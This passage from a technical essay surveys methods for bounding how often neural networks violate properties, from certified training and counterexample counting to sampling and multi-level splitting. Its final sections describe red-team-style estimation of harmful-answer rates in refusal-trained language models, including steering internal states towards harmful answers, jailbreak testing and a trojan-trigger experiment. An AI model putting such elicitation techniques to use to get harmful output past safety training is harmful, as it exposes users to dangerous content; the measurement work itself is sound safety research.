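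In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed training for this looser kind of robustness because training against the worst case reduces ordinary accuracy so much. According to Zhang and Sun, their method loses about 5% of accuracy when κ is 10%, whereas training for provable worst-case robustness can lose 35%. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way gave the right label and met the looser requirement for 90.63% of images, almost exactly the estimated cap. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for the smaller loss. As the number of dimensions grows, the best classifier under the looser requirement approaches the ordinary accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier, but the best classifier under the worst-case requirement does not.

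These accuracy figures are for a κ of 10%, which is far too high for most safety-critical uses. They show that tolerating some counterexamples can preserve a lot of accuracy, but not how much it would preserve at a failure rate that a safety engineer might accept.

### What provable robustness costs in accuracy

The accuracy that networks lose in practice is stronger evidence than a theoretical cap, because it doesn't depend on an estimated distribution. There are two main ways to train against the worst case. Adversarial training searches for a counterexample near each training image and trains the network to get it right. Certified training also penalises the network when interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on its outputs, so that a verification tool can prove robustness more easily.

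Melis and colleagues combined the two. They first produced a "teacher" by adversarial training, then trained a second network of the same design to match the teacher's outputs on attacked images while keeping its own bounds tight. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, had used a similar method but matched the values inside the networks instead of their outputs. The last row of the table comes from De Palma and the others from Melis and colleagues.

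| Images and allowed change | Certified network: correct on unaltered images | Certified network: correct and proved robust | Teacher: correct on unaltered images | Teacher: correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 88.7% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | 73.6% | 42.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% | 46.8% | 33.2% |
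| ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 40.3% | 25.3% |

These were the best certified accuracies for ReLU networks when the two papers appeared, and progress has been slow. The 65.1% for CIFAR-10 is about two points above the best result of 2023. At 8/255, SortNet, a specialised design without ReLUs, reaches 40.4%, which is higher than the network in the table.

In every row, the teacher is more accurate than the certified network, both on unaltered images and under attack, but its robustness is hard to prove. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on ten images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and obtained no proofs. De Palma allowed up to ten minutes per image with a similar teacher and proved robustness for 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from making the network easy to verify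 rather than from making it robust. Better verification tools could reduce that loss.

Out of 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the certified network for 2/255 would mislabel about 2,080 and its teacher about 1,130. For now, a user who expects no tampering would almost double the number of errors by choosing the network with proofs. This seems to me the best argument for tolerating some counterexamples in image classifiers, and it holds even if Zhang and Sun's cap is wrong.

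Randomised smoothing is another compromise. It gives a statistical guarantee that no change within a certain straight-line distance alters the smoothed label. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 85.4% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, with guarantees for 44.3% of images at a distance of 0.75. On ImageNet, the figures were 72.3% and 32.7%, at a distance of 1.5. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the balls have different shapes and sizes. But here too, guarantees for ordinary photographs still cover only a minority of images once the ball is reasonably large.

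### Where the limits don't apply

The handwritten digits are an exception. The certified network's accuracy on unaltered images is within half a point of its teacher's, and there is a proof for 98.5% of those images. The classes are easy to tell apart, and changes of this size don't turn one digit into another. Zhang and Sun likewise found that their caps fell as the ball grew, and fell faster for some datasets than for others. A limit calculated for one dataset and one ball is therefore weak evidence about other problems.

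It applies even less to small controllers. The lookup table for ACAS Xu contains one right answer for each combination of distances, angles and speeds, so the labels are unambiguous. The advice still has to change somewhere, and a robustness requirement would fail near each change, as it did in the one-dimensional example. But the important properties of a controller don't usually require robustness around every input. "Turn right if an intruder is near and approaching from the left" requires the same answer throughout a region. A network can give that answer everywhere in the region because no classes overlap there, and Reluplex proved that one of the networks does.

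If a controller has counterexamples to such a property, its designers can often remove them. They can retrain the network, or add a few lines of code that override its output and command a right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They can't add a similar rule for pedestrians, because the code would first have to recognise a pedestrian.

Webb and colleagues also discuss ACAS Xu, and describe violations of its properties as events that cause collisions. Anyone who wants to leave counterexamples in a network like this has to show that they are harmless, or that the people at risk or their regulators have accepted them. It is not enough to say that training is statistical and that perfection is out of reach.

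## Computing the frequency from the network's structure

The simplest way to measure how often a network violates a property is to run it on random inputs and count the failures. The alternative is to compute the violation rate from the network's weights, much as exhaustive verifiers determine whether a property always holds. This can give answers that are certain, but it is slow, and so far it has mostly worked for small networks or networks with few inputs.

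### Counting the solutions of a formula

Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ in 2019 for binarized networks, where every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron outputs one of two values. Each neuron therefore follows a rule such as "on if at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are on". If the inputs are also bits, a single logical formula can combine all the rules with the condition that the property fails. The inputs that satisfy the formula are the counterexamples.

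The translation has to preserve the number of solutions, which is harder than preserving whether any exist. To keep the formula short, NPAQ adds helper variables for intermediate results. If the formula leaves a helper variable free, the same input appears in several solutions. For example, the rule "x1 and x3 are both on" holds for only one input, but its translation has two solutions, because one helper variable can take either value. This doesn't affect an exhaustive verifier, which needs only one solution. NPAQ therefore counts distinct settings of the input variables, and Baluta and colleagues prove that these match the counterexamples one to one.

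There are usually too many solutions to list, so NPAQ uses an approximate counter. The counter divides the solutions at random into buckets of roughly equal size, counts those in one bucket, and multiplies by the number of buckets. It creates the buckets with conditions such as "an even number of these randomly chosen variables are true". About half of the solutions meet each condition, so twenty conditions give 2²⁰ buckets, or about a million. If a logic solver finds 40 solutions in one bucket, the estimate is about 42 million.

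The user chooses a tolerance ε (not the radius of a perturbation ball here) and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate then satisfies

true count / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × true count.

By default, ε is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. If the true count is 1,000, the estimate will be between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time. This range is wide, but it scales with the count, so the estimate is still useful when failures are rare. If one input in a billion is a counterexample, NPAQ's estimate is within a factor of 1.8 with the same probability, whereas random sampling would need billions of draws to find a few counterexamples.

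Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. Some classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, and others predicted income from census records. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. On three formulas, reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 took about 16 times as long but changed the counts by at most about 10%, so the estimates may be much more accurate than the default guarantee requires.

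One experiment measured robustness by counting how many ways of flipping a few pixels would change a digit's label. For the most accurate of four networks, 38.7% of the ways to flip five pixels changed the label, compared with 22% to 28% for the others. But NPAQ ran out of time on 17 of that network's 30 images, and the other 13 may not be typical. NPAQ finished every image when at most two pixels were flipped, and the share was then highest for a less accurate network, at 15.6%, compared with 13.2% for the most accurate one.

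The guarantee is also too loose to settle such rankings. Two estimates that are each within a factor of 1.8 of the truth can differ by a factor of 3.2 even when the true counts are equal. This weakens the finding that training for robustness made networks less robust. That finding held in 11 of 16 comparisons, and some of the differences were small, such as 615 counterexamples against 561.

NPAQ wasn't necessary for these robustness tests. A 10 × 10 image has 75,287,520 variants with exactly five flipped pixels. Jia and Rinard ran small aircraft networks on 860,672 inputs in under a second, so checking all the variants of an image should take minutes and would give an exact count. NPAQ is more useful for the trojan experiments, where 2⁹⁶ possible images contain the trigger. For one network, the attack succeeded on 77.7% of test images with the trigger but on only 0.19% of all possible images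 with it. Almost all of those images look like random noise, and NPAQ gives each of them the same weight as an image of a digit.

### Why exact counting is harder than finding one counterexample

Counting a network's counterexamples also shows whether it has any, so exact counting is at least as hard as exhaustive verification, and probably much harder. The contest's puzzle networks have a counterexample exactly when a logic puzzle has a solution. Such networks can be built so that each solution gives exactly one counterexample, so a tool that counted counterexamples could also count the solutions of any such puzzle.

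Computer scientists call this class of counting problems #P ("sharp P"), and a problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in the class. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, if every clause of a puzzle contains only two variables, there is a fast way to find a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to count all the solutions. Baluta and colleagues proved that counting counterexamples is #P-hard for binarized networks. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) extended this result to ordinary networks whose inputs take finitely many values in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*.

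Accepting some error makes the problem easier, but how much easier depends on the kind of error. A relative tolerance such as NPAQ's still requires distinguishing zero counterexamples from one, and therefore determining whether the property always holds. NPAQ does this with a logic solver, which can take exponential time. Baluta and colleagues point out that no method, including random sampling, can guarantee a relative tolerance in polynomial time unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists believe.

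This difficulty disappears with an absolute tolerance of, say, one percentage point. Rates of zero and one in a billion may then get the same answer, and a fixed number of random draws is enough however large the network is. Measuring therefore reliably takes less computation than proving only when there is no need to distinguish very rare failures from none at all.

Marzari and colleagues also built an exact counter, but exact counting is slow. The counter uses a standard verifier to check whether the property fails anywhere in a region of inputs and whether it holds anywhere in that region. If either answer is no, the region is settled. Otherwise, the counter cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. This took between three and four hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it was unfinished after 24 hours.

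CountingProVe, an approximate method, cuts the region in two so that each part contains about half of a sample of counterexamples. It keeps one part at random and repeats the process until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count. Each counterexample has a 1 in 2ˢ chance of remaining after s cuts, so multiplying the final count by 2ˢ gives the correct number of counterexamples on average, even if the cuts are uneven.

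An estimate that is right on average can still be far too high. CountingProVe therefore divides each estimate by 2^β, where β is a small positive number, and takes the lowest of t independent runs. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a given multiple of its average, each reduced estimate is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). The lowest is too high only if all of them are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or less than 1%. Applying the same procedure to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

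On one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took about four hours to bound one property's violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, ran the same network on a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds and found a rate of 0.75%. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points at 99% confidence. CountingProVe's guarantee is also statistical, so using the network's structure had no advantage over random sampling in this case.

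### Branch and bound for probabilities

A method that analyzes the network can be worth the computation if its answers are certain. Boetius and colleagues get such answers by adapting branch and bound. They cut the input region into boxes and bound the violation rate as in the earlier example with 256 squares. The rate is at least the total probability of the boxes where the property provably fails, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes. The method then cuts the most probable undecided boxes and repeats.

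The small network from the earlier example outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.8), and the property is that the output is zero. After cutting the unit square into quarters, the method proves the property on three of them and leaves the top right one undecided, so the violation rate is between 0 and 25%. Cutting the undecided quarter into four narrows the range to between 0 and 6.25%, and a third round of cuts narrows it to between 0 and 4.69%. After the fourth round, the smallest cells are the size of those in the earlier 16-by-16 grid, and the range is 1.17% to 3.91%, around the true rate of 2%. Because the method never cuts a settled cell again, it needs only 25 interval calculations instead of 256.

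The example also shows why extra inputs require so much more computation. The undecided cells lie along the line where x1 + x2 = 1.8, and their number roughly doubles each time the cells halve in width. With n inputs, the boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so the number of undecided cells grows by a factor of about 2^(n−1) while their total probability halves. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes about twice as many cells with two inputs, 16 times as many with five, and 128 times as many with eight.

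Boetius and colleagues computed violation rates for the ACAS Xu property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. The last two rows come from ProVe_SLR, a faster exact counter whose developers measured its running times on different hardware.

| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
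| Range after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Range after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time to compute the exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

The third network violates the property about 15 times as often as the second. The method takes an hour to show this, because after one minute it still can't rule out a rate of zero for the second network. Between one minute and one hour, the ranges for the first and third networks narrowed by a factor of about 2.6. The scaling argument implies a factor of 2.8 for five inputs and 60 times as much computing.

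In another test, Boetius and colleagues measured how often each of the five possible decisions occurs when the inputs change slightly. Their method took an average of 21 seconds per problem, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. The comparison is indirect because SpaceScanner's code isn't public, and its time comes from its developers' own tests, which used different starting points and faster hardware. Only two of the five inputs varied, which makes these problems much easier than those in the table.

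To find the method's limits, they trained networks to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and checked whether the predictions favoured one sex. With a single layer of ten neurons, the method took less than 30 minutes for up to seven input variables, but exceeded the one-hour limit for eight. With four variables, using even 10,000 neurons hardly affected the running time. However, the larger networks were no better at this simple task, so they may not have computed anything more complicated than the small ones. The tests ran on a desktop computer without a graphics card, but by the scaling argument, faster hardware would probably add only a few more inputs.

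The method works with any input distribution that has a formula for the probability of a box, so it doesn't have to weight all inputs equally. The census test used a distribution fitted to the data. The bounds are certain apart from rounding errors in the probability calculations, and Boetius and colleagues leave dealing with those errors for later work.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Dividing up the input region is impractical for photographs with thousands of pixel values, so exhaustive verifiers often split on neurons instead. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) extends this approach to probabilities.

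On the small network, one such split is enough. The property fails exactly when the ReLU is active, that is, when x1 + x2 is greater than 1.8. These inputs form a triangle, and its area gives the violation rate, 2%, without a grid. In a larger network, each combination of active and inactive neurons gives a region bounded by many linear inequalities. BaB-prob bounds the probability of each region until the total is clearly above or below a threshold.

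Such a region, unlike a box, has no simple formula for its probability. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound and complete if these probabilities are exact. In practice, they estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the answer has only a statistical guarantee, with a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

The experiments tested whether networks satisfied a property with probability at least 95% under Gaussian input noise, with a limit of two minutes per problem. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, Boetius and colleagues' older method solved 92% of the problems and BaB-prob solved 48%. On sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, BaB-prob solved almost all of them and the older method 42%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, with 3,072 inputs, BaB-prob solved 57% and the older method 7%. PROVEN, which computes linear bounds once and never splits, solved 49% of the CIFAR-100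 problems, so splitting added little there.

The contest's CIFAR-100 networks have at least 48 times as many parameters as NPAQ's largest. But plain sampling can answer the same question for networks of any size. If a network gives an acceptable output for all of 180 random noisy copies of an image, we can be 99.99% confident that its probability of doing so is at least 95%, because 0.95¹⁸⁰ is less than 1 in 10,000. Wang and Tsiotras compare BaB-prob only with other methods that analyse the network's structure. Structural analysis would be more valuable when the answer must be certain or when the violation rate is very low, which their main experiments don't test.

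### Finding where the counterexamples are

Analysing the network's structure can also show which inputs violate the property, while a violation rate alone doesn't. Engineers need to know which inputs these are if they want to retrain the network or override its output.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates the preimage of an output, which is the set of all inputs that lead to it, as a collection of non-overlapping polytopes (regions with flat sides). It derives the polytopes from the linear bounds that exhaustive verifiers already use. In the small network, the ReLU is never less than x1 + x2 − 1.8, so the output is positive wherever that expression is positive. This single bound identifies the whole triangle of counterexamples.

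It doesn't show that the rest of the square is free of violations. The best linear upper bound on the output over the whole square is 0.1(x1 + x2), which is positive everywhere except at the corner (0, 0), so at this stage one can prove only that the violation rate is between 2% and 100%. Splitting on the ReLU makes both bounds exact. In general, PREMAP keeps splitting on inputs or neurons, and at every stage it has an inner approximation that lies within the true set and an outer one that contains it.

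In one test, a network with 20 hidden neurons selected one of four parking lots based on a vehicle's position. An exact method took more than 50 minutes per lot and described each preimage with 7 to 20 polytopes. PREMAP took just over a second and used at most four polytopes, and its inner approximations covered 92% to 96% of the true preimage. Zhang and colleagues also apply PREMAP to a handwritten-digit classifier from the verification contest, where they recommend splitting on neurons because there are so many inputs.

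If the inner approximation for the desired output fills at least 99% of the input region, the violation rate under equal weighting is at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound and, with neuron splitting, complete. But calculating the exact volume of a polytope takes a lot of computation, so they estimate volumes by sampling. The total size of the polytopes is therefore known only approximately, even though the property is certain to hold inside them.

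ε-ProVe, the tool that Marzari and colleagues introduced for listing safe regions, gives up certainty about the regions too. It runs the network on 3,500 random points in a box. If the property holds at all of them, it lists the box as safe, and if it fails at all of them, it discards the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and tries again. If more than 0.5% of a box consisted of counterexamples, the chance of missing them all would be less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes on the list, one can therefore be 99.9% confident that none of them exceeds 0.5%.

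ε-ProVe scales better than exact counting. For a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, it took a minute to list 545 boxes covering 64.7% of the input region, while sampling suggested that the property held on 67.6%. On the ACAS Xu network with a violation rate of 0.75%, it listed 2,462 boxes covering 97.5% of the region in 27 seconds. But the guarantee allows violations on up to 0.5% of each box, which is two-thirds of the rate for the whole region, so it barely distinguishes the listed boxes from an average part of the region. For two other networks, ε-ProVe listed the entire region as safe, and Marzari and colleagues confirmed with an exhaustive verifier that the region contained no counterexamples.

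## Estimating the frequency by sampling

Running a network on random inputs and counting the failures works for networks of any size or design, and the tester doesn't need to see the weights. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for AI regulation, favours statistical testing for this reason, but warns that the reliability of the results depends on how the inputs are sampled. The main drawback is the number of inputs needed, which grows as failures become rarer.

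### When no failure turns up

Suppose a network gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its violation rate is p, it passes each trial with probability 1 − p and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n draws would be above 95%. This rule gave the bound of 2 in a million for the 1.5 million simulated aircraft encounters. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4.6 million for 99%.

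A network that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, three million draws contain 1.5 failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 22%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. A tester who then keeps drawing until the bound is low enough no longer has 95% confidence, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck.

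In tests by Baluta and colleagues, large image classifiers took about 0.003 seconds per input on a graphics card. At that speed, three million draws take two and a half hours, and the three billion needed for a bound of one in a billion take 104 days. Estimating the failure rate requires more draws than bounding it. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy is roughly inversely proportional to the rate. About 100 failures give a relative standard error of 10%, so estimating a rate of one in a million that accurately takes about 100 million draws.

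### PROVERO's shortcut for clear cases

Often the tester only wants to know whether the rate is below a threshold, and a few draws may be enough. If a network fails on 30% of inputs and the limit is 10%, a precise estimate is unnecessary. PROVERO, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, takes advantage of this. It has to distinguish rates up to the threshold θ from rates above θ + η, with an error probability of at most δ.

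The calculation uses Chernoff bounds, which limit how far an observed share is likely to stray from the true rate. With N draws and a true rate p, the observed share exceeds p by m or more with probability at most e^(−Nm²/3p), and falls short of it by m or more with probability at most e^(−Nm²/2p). The direct method draws enough inputs to get within η/2 of the true rate, whatever that rate is. Since p could be as high as 1, this takes 12 × ln(1/δ) / η² draws, which is over 55 million when θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01.

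PROVERO instead runs a series of cheaper tests. Each test uses two rates, θ₁ and a higher one, θ₂. It draws a single set of samples and compares the share of failures with a cut-off between the two rates, answering "yes" below the cut-off and "no" above it. One set of samples thus tests two hypotheses, that the rate is at most θ₁ and that it is above θ₂. To keep the probability of error at or below δ in both cases, the test uses

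N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² × ln(1/δ) / (θ₂ − θ₁)²

draws. The squared gap in the denominator makes a test cheap when the two rates are far apart.

PROVERO therefore starts with the widest gaps. In the example, it first tests 0 against 0.1. If the result is "yes", PROVERO stops and returns "yes", because that result would be very unlikely if the rate were above 0.1. Otherwise it tests 0.101 against 1, and returns "no" if the result is "no". If neither test is conclusive, it halves both intervals towards the threshold, to 0.05–0.1 and about 0.101–0.55, and repeats the tests. Once both intervals have shrunk to the width of η, it compares 0.1 with 0.101 directly.

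Each test can give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides the allowed error probability, δ, among the tests. With at most n tests, each is allowed an error probability of δ/n, and the probability that any of them is wrong is at most δ. In the example, n is about 19. Dividing δ by 19 raises the number of draws per test by only about 64%, because that number depends on the logarithm of δ. Baluta and colleagues calculate that PROVERO needs 4,246 draws instead of 55 million when the true rate is 0.3.

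The 55 million is a weak baseline, though, because a single test designed for rates near 0.1 would need only about 2 million draws if it used exact binomial probabilities instead of Chernoff bounds. When failures are rare, PROVERO can even need more draws than a single exact test. On classifiers of handwritten digits, with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, PROVERO took an average of 80,424 draws, 687 times fewer than the direct method. A single exact test gives the same guarantee with about 10,600 draws, by answering "yes" if at most four fail.

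PROVERO's published guarantee also does not always hold, because the first Chernoff bound above requires m to be no larger than p, and some early tests do not meet this condition. With θ and η both at 0.001 and δ at 0.01, the first test draws about 16 inputs and returns "no" after a single failure. A network with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 should get "yes" at least 99% of the time, but it has a 1.6% chance of failing at least once in 16 draws. PROVERO can therefore reject acceptable networks slightly more often than promised, but the chance of wrongly approving a network is still within the promised 1%.

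### Results on large networks

Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO with ERAN, an exhaustive verifier that they describe as the most scalable of its time. They tested both on five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each classifier had 15 to 50 million hidden units. ERAN timed out on all five. PROVERO finished every image within 2,000 seconds, though in less than 2% of cases it finished without an answer.

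They also tested 33 networks for handwritten digits, with up to about 90,000 hidden units. When each pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, ERAN was inconclusive for over half of the images. PROVERO returned a "yes" or "no" in more than 95% of the cases where ERAN was inconclusive. Whenever ERAN proved robustness, PROVERO also returned "yes".

However, ERAN tried to prove that the perturbation ball contained no counterexamples, whereas PROVERO, for the ImageNet networks, checked whether counterexamples made up less than 0.1% or 1% of the ball, within a margin of the same size. A share that small doesn't rule out a counterexample very close to the image. Lowering the threshold to one in a million would take millions of draws for each image, and hours instead of minutes. ERAN's failures also reflect the limits of verifiers in 2020, since α,β-CROWN has by now proved properties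 of VGG-16, one of the five designs.

### Splitting a rare failure into commoner steps

For much rarer failures, Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which needs a score that shows how close each input comes to a failure. The small network from earlier fails when x1 + x2 is above 1.8, so its score can be x1 + x2 − 1.8. The method draws points from the unit square and finds the level that only the highest-scoring 10% exceed, which is x1 + x2 ≈ 1.55. Of the points above that level, 20% fail, so the violation rate is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

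This saves nothing when failures are so common, but suppose we replace 1.8 with 1.9998. Now only 2 points in 100 million fail, and plain sampling needs 50 million draws to find one on average. Splitting raises the level seven times, each time keeping the best tenth of the remaining points. Seven such steps have a combined probability of 10⁻⁷, and 20% of the points that remain are failures, which gives 0.2 × 10⁻⁷, or 2 in 100 million. In general, with levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero, where failure begins,

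P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

None of the factors is small, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate each of them.

To replace the discarded points, Webb and colleagues copied the survivors at random until they had the original number again, usually 10,000. They then moved each copy in up to 2,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the score below the current level. The steps spread the copies over the region that remains, but 2,000 steps for each of 10,000 points means up to 20 million runs of the network per round. If no counterexample exists, the level never reaches zero, so the procedure stops when its running estimate falls below a preset minimum and returns a rate of zero.

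The main test used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough that exhaustive verifiers had settled all 500 of its properties, finding counterexamples to 172 and none to the other 328. Webb and colleagues ran splitting on every property and compared it with plain sampling, which used 10 billion draws per property. Splitting found at least one counterexample for each of the 172, while plain sampling found none for 8 of them. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. Plain sampling still gave a useful bound for the 8 properties it got wrong, because by the 3/n rule, 10 billion draws without a counterexample imply a rate below 3 in 10 billion.

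Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate. Its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for both methods to measure.

Later work has mostly tried to make the random steps more efficient. Zhao lists 15 studies from 2019 to 2024 that estimate how often random perturbations or similar changes cause failures. One uses a variant of splitting called "last particle", and another uses the network's gradients to guide the steps. Zhao notes that there was no common benchmark, which makes it hard to tell which method is best.

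### Why a splitting estimate is weaker than a bound

The 3/n bound holds for every network. Splitting, however, depends on the score leading towards all of the failures and on the random steps reaching every part of the remaining region, neither of which is guaranteed.

Suppose the modified small network also fails in a square elsewhere, with sides of length 0.001, and that the scores around this square can't be used to locate it. Its area is one in a million, 50 times the area of the failing corner. The first 10,000 points have only a 1% chance of including one from the square. If they miss it, the later rounds all move towards the corner, and the estimate is 2 in 100 million, about 50 times too low. Three million plain draws would have a 95% chance of finding the square.

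Repeating the procedure would probably not expose the error, because most runs would miss the square and agree closely with one another. Webb and colleagues report very little variation over 30 runs, but this shows only that the estimates are consistent. Agreement with plain sampling is better evidence, but it can be checked only where failures are fairly common. In one experiment, they set the minimum probability at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is far too small to check by plain sampling.

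Splitting gives the right answer on average if the random steps work perfectly and the scores vary continuously. But real runs use a finite number of steps from copied starting points, and Webb and colleagues found that some settings biased the results for rarer failures. A positive estimate proves that the property can fail, because the method has to find a counterexample first. An estimate of zero comes with no stated probability of being wrong, unlike a result from PROVERO, as Baluta and colleagues point out when they compare the two methods.

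Bai and colleagues found a way to avoid missing a region, though it has a drawback. They use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where failures are more common and then corrects for the difference. On the original small network, for example, one could draw points only from the top right quarter of the square. About 8% of them would fail, and multiplying by the quarter's share of the square gives 0.08 × 0.25 = 2%. In general, the method weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one.

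The new distribution has to cover every region where the network fails. If it rarely samples one of them, the few draws that land there get very large weights and can make the estimate badly wrong. For ReLU networks and Gaussian inputs, Bai and colleagues use an optimisation program to find the most probable points of all the failure regions, then centre the new distribution on them. They prove that the number of draws needed doesn't grow too quickly as failures become rarer. But finding every failure region also settles whether any exists, so this guarantee requires solving the exhaustive problem first.

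### Rare outputs of language models

Recent work has applied these methods to language models, which continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The models normally choose each token at random, with probabilities they compute from the text so far. A rate can therefore describe how often random inputs lead to a bad output, or how often a single input does when it is run repeatedly.

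In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often three small language models output particular tokens on random inputs, such as strings of Python code ending in a colon. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable token. The tokens' true rates, which Wu and Hilton measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so few that plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

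Some methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the target token more likely. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's internal state just before the output in each of 65,536 runs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This produces 4.3 billion artificial states, and QLD counts how many would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

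Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD, and both were better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods like QLD, because searching for an input that produces a given output is sometimes infeasible. In their example, a model computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but one can estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

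Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reexamined the same models and tokens. They pointed out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which would be unknown in practice. Without that adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates tended to be too high.

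Parulekar and Liu's method applies multi-level splitting to the model's internal states, since small random steps work poorly on text. Its estimates were closer to the true rates on average but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method came first on two models and tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates counted much more, QLD came first because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias. The new method also requires assuming a distribution for the internal states, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit.

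### Harmful answers to a fixed question

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models and complete answers. It put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most probable token at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled tokens at random instead, and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest model by this measure, Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

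To estimate such rates with fewer answers, they made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal states in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled from a mixture of the unsafe and original models, and weighted each answer by how likely the original was to give it. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000, whereas plain sampling of 500 answers would find no harmful ones 95% of the time.

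The saving is well supported for rates down to about 1 in 1,000, but less so below that. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain draws, which contain only one harmful answer on average when the rate is 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates, such as 5 in a trillion, are far lower and remain unconfirmed. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. More sampling won't correct that model's mistakes.

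Other researchers avoid building an unsafe model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to turn out badly, much as splitting does. *SCARCE* (2026) combines splitting with statistical tests that remain valid no matter when sampling stops, and applies it to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework with error analysis, and describes the field as "still in its infancy".

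### Forecasting beyond the sample

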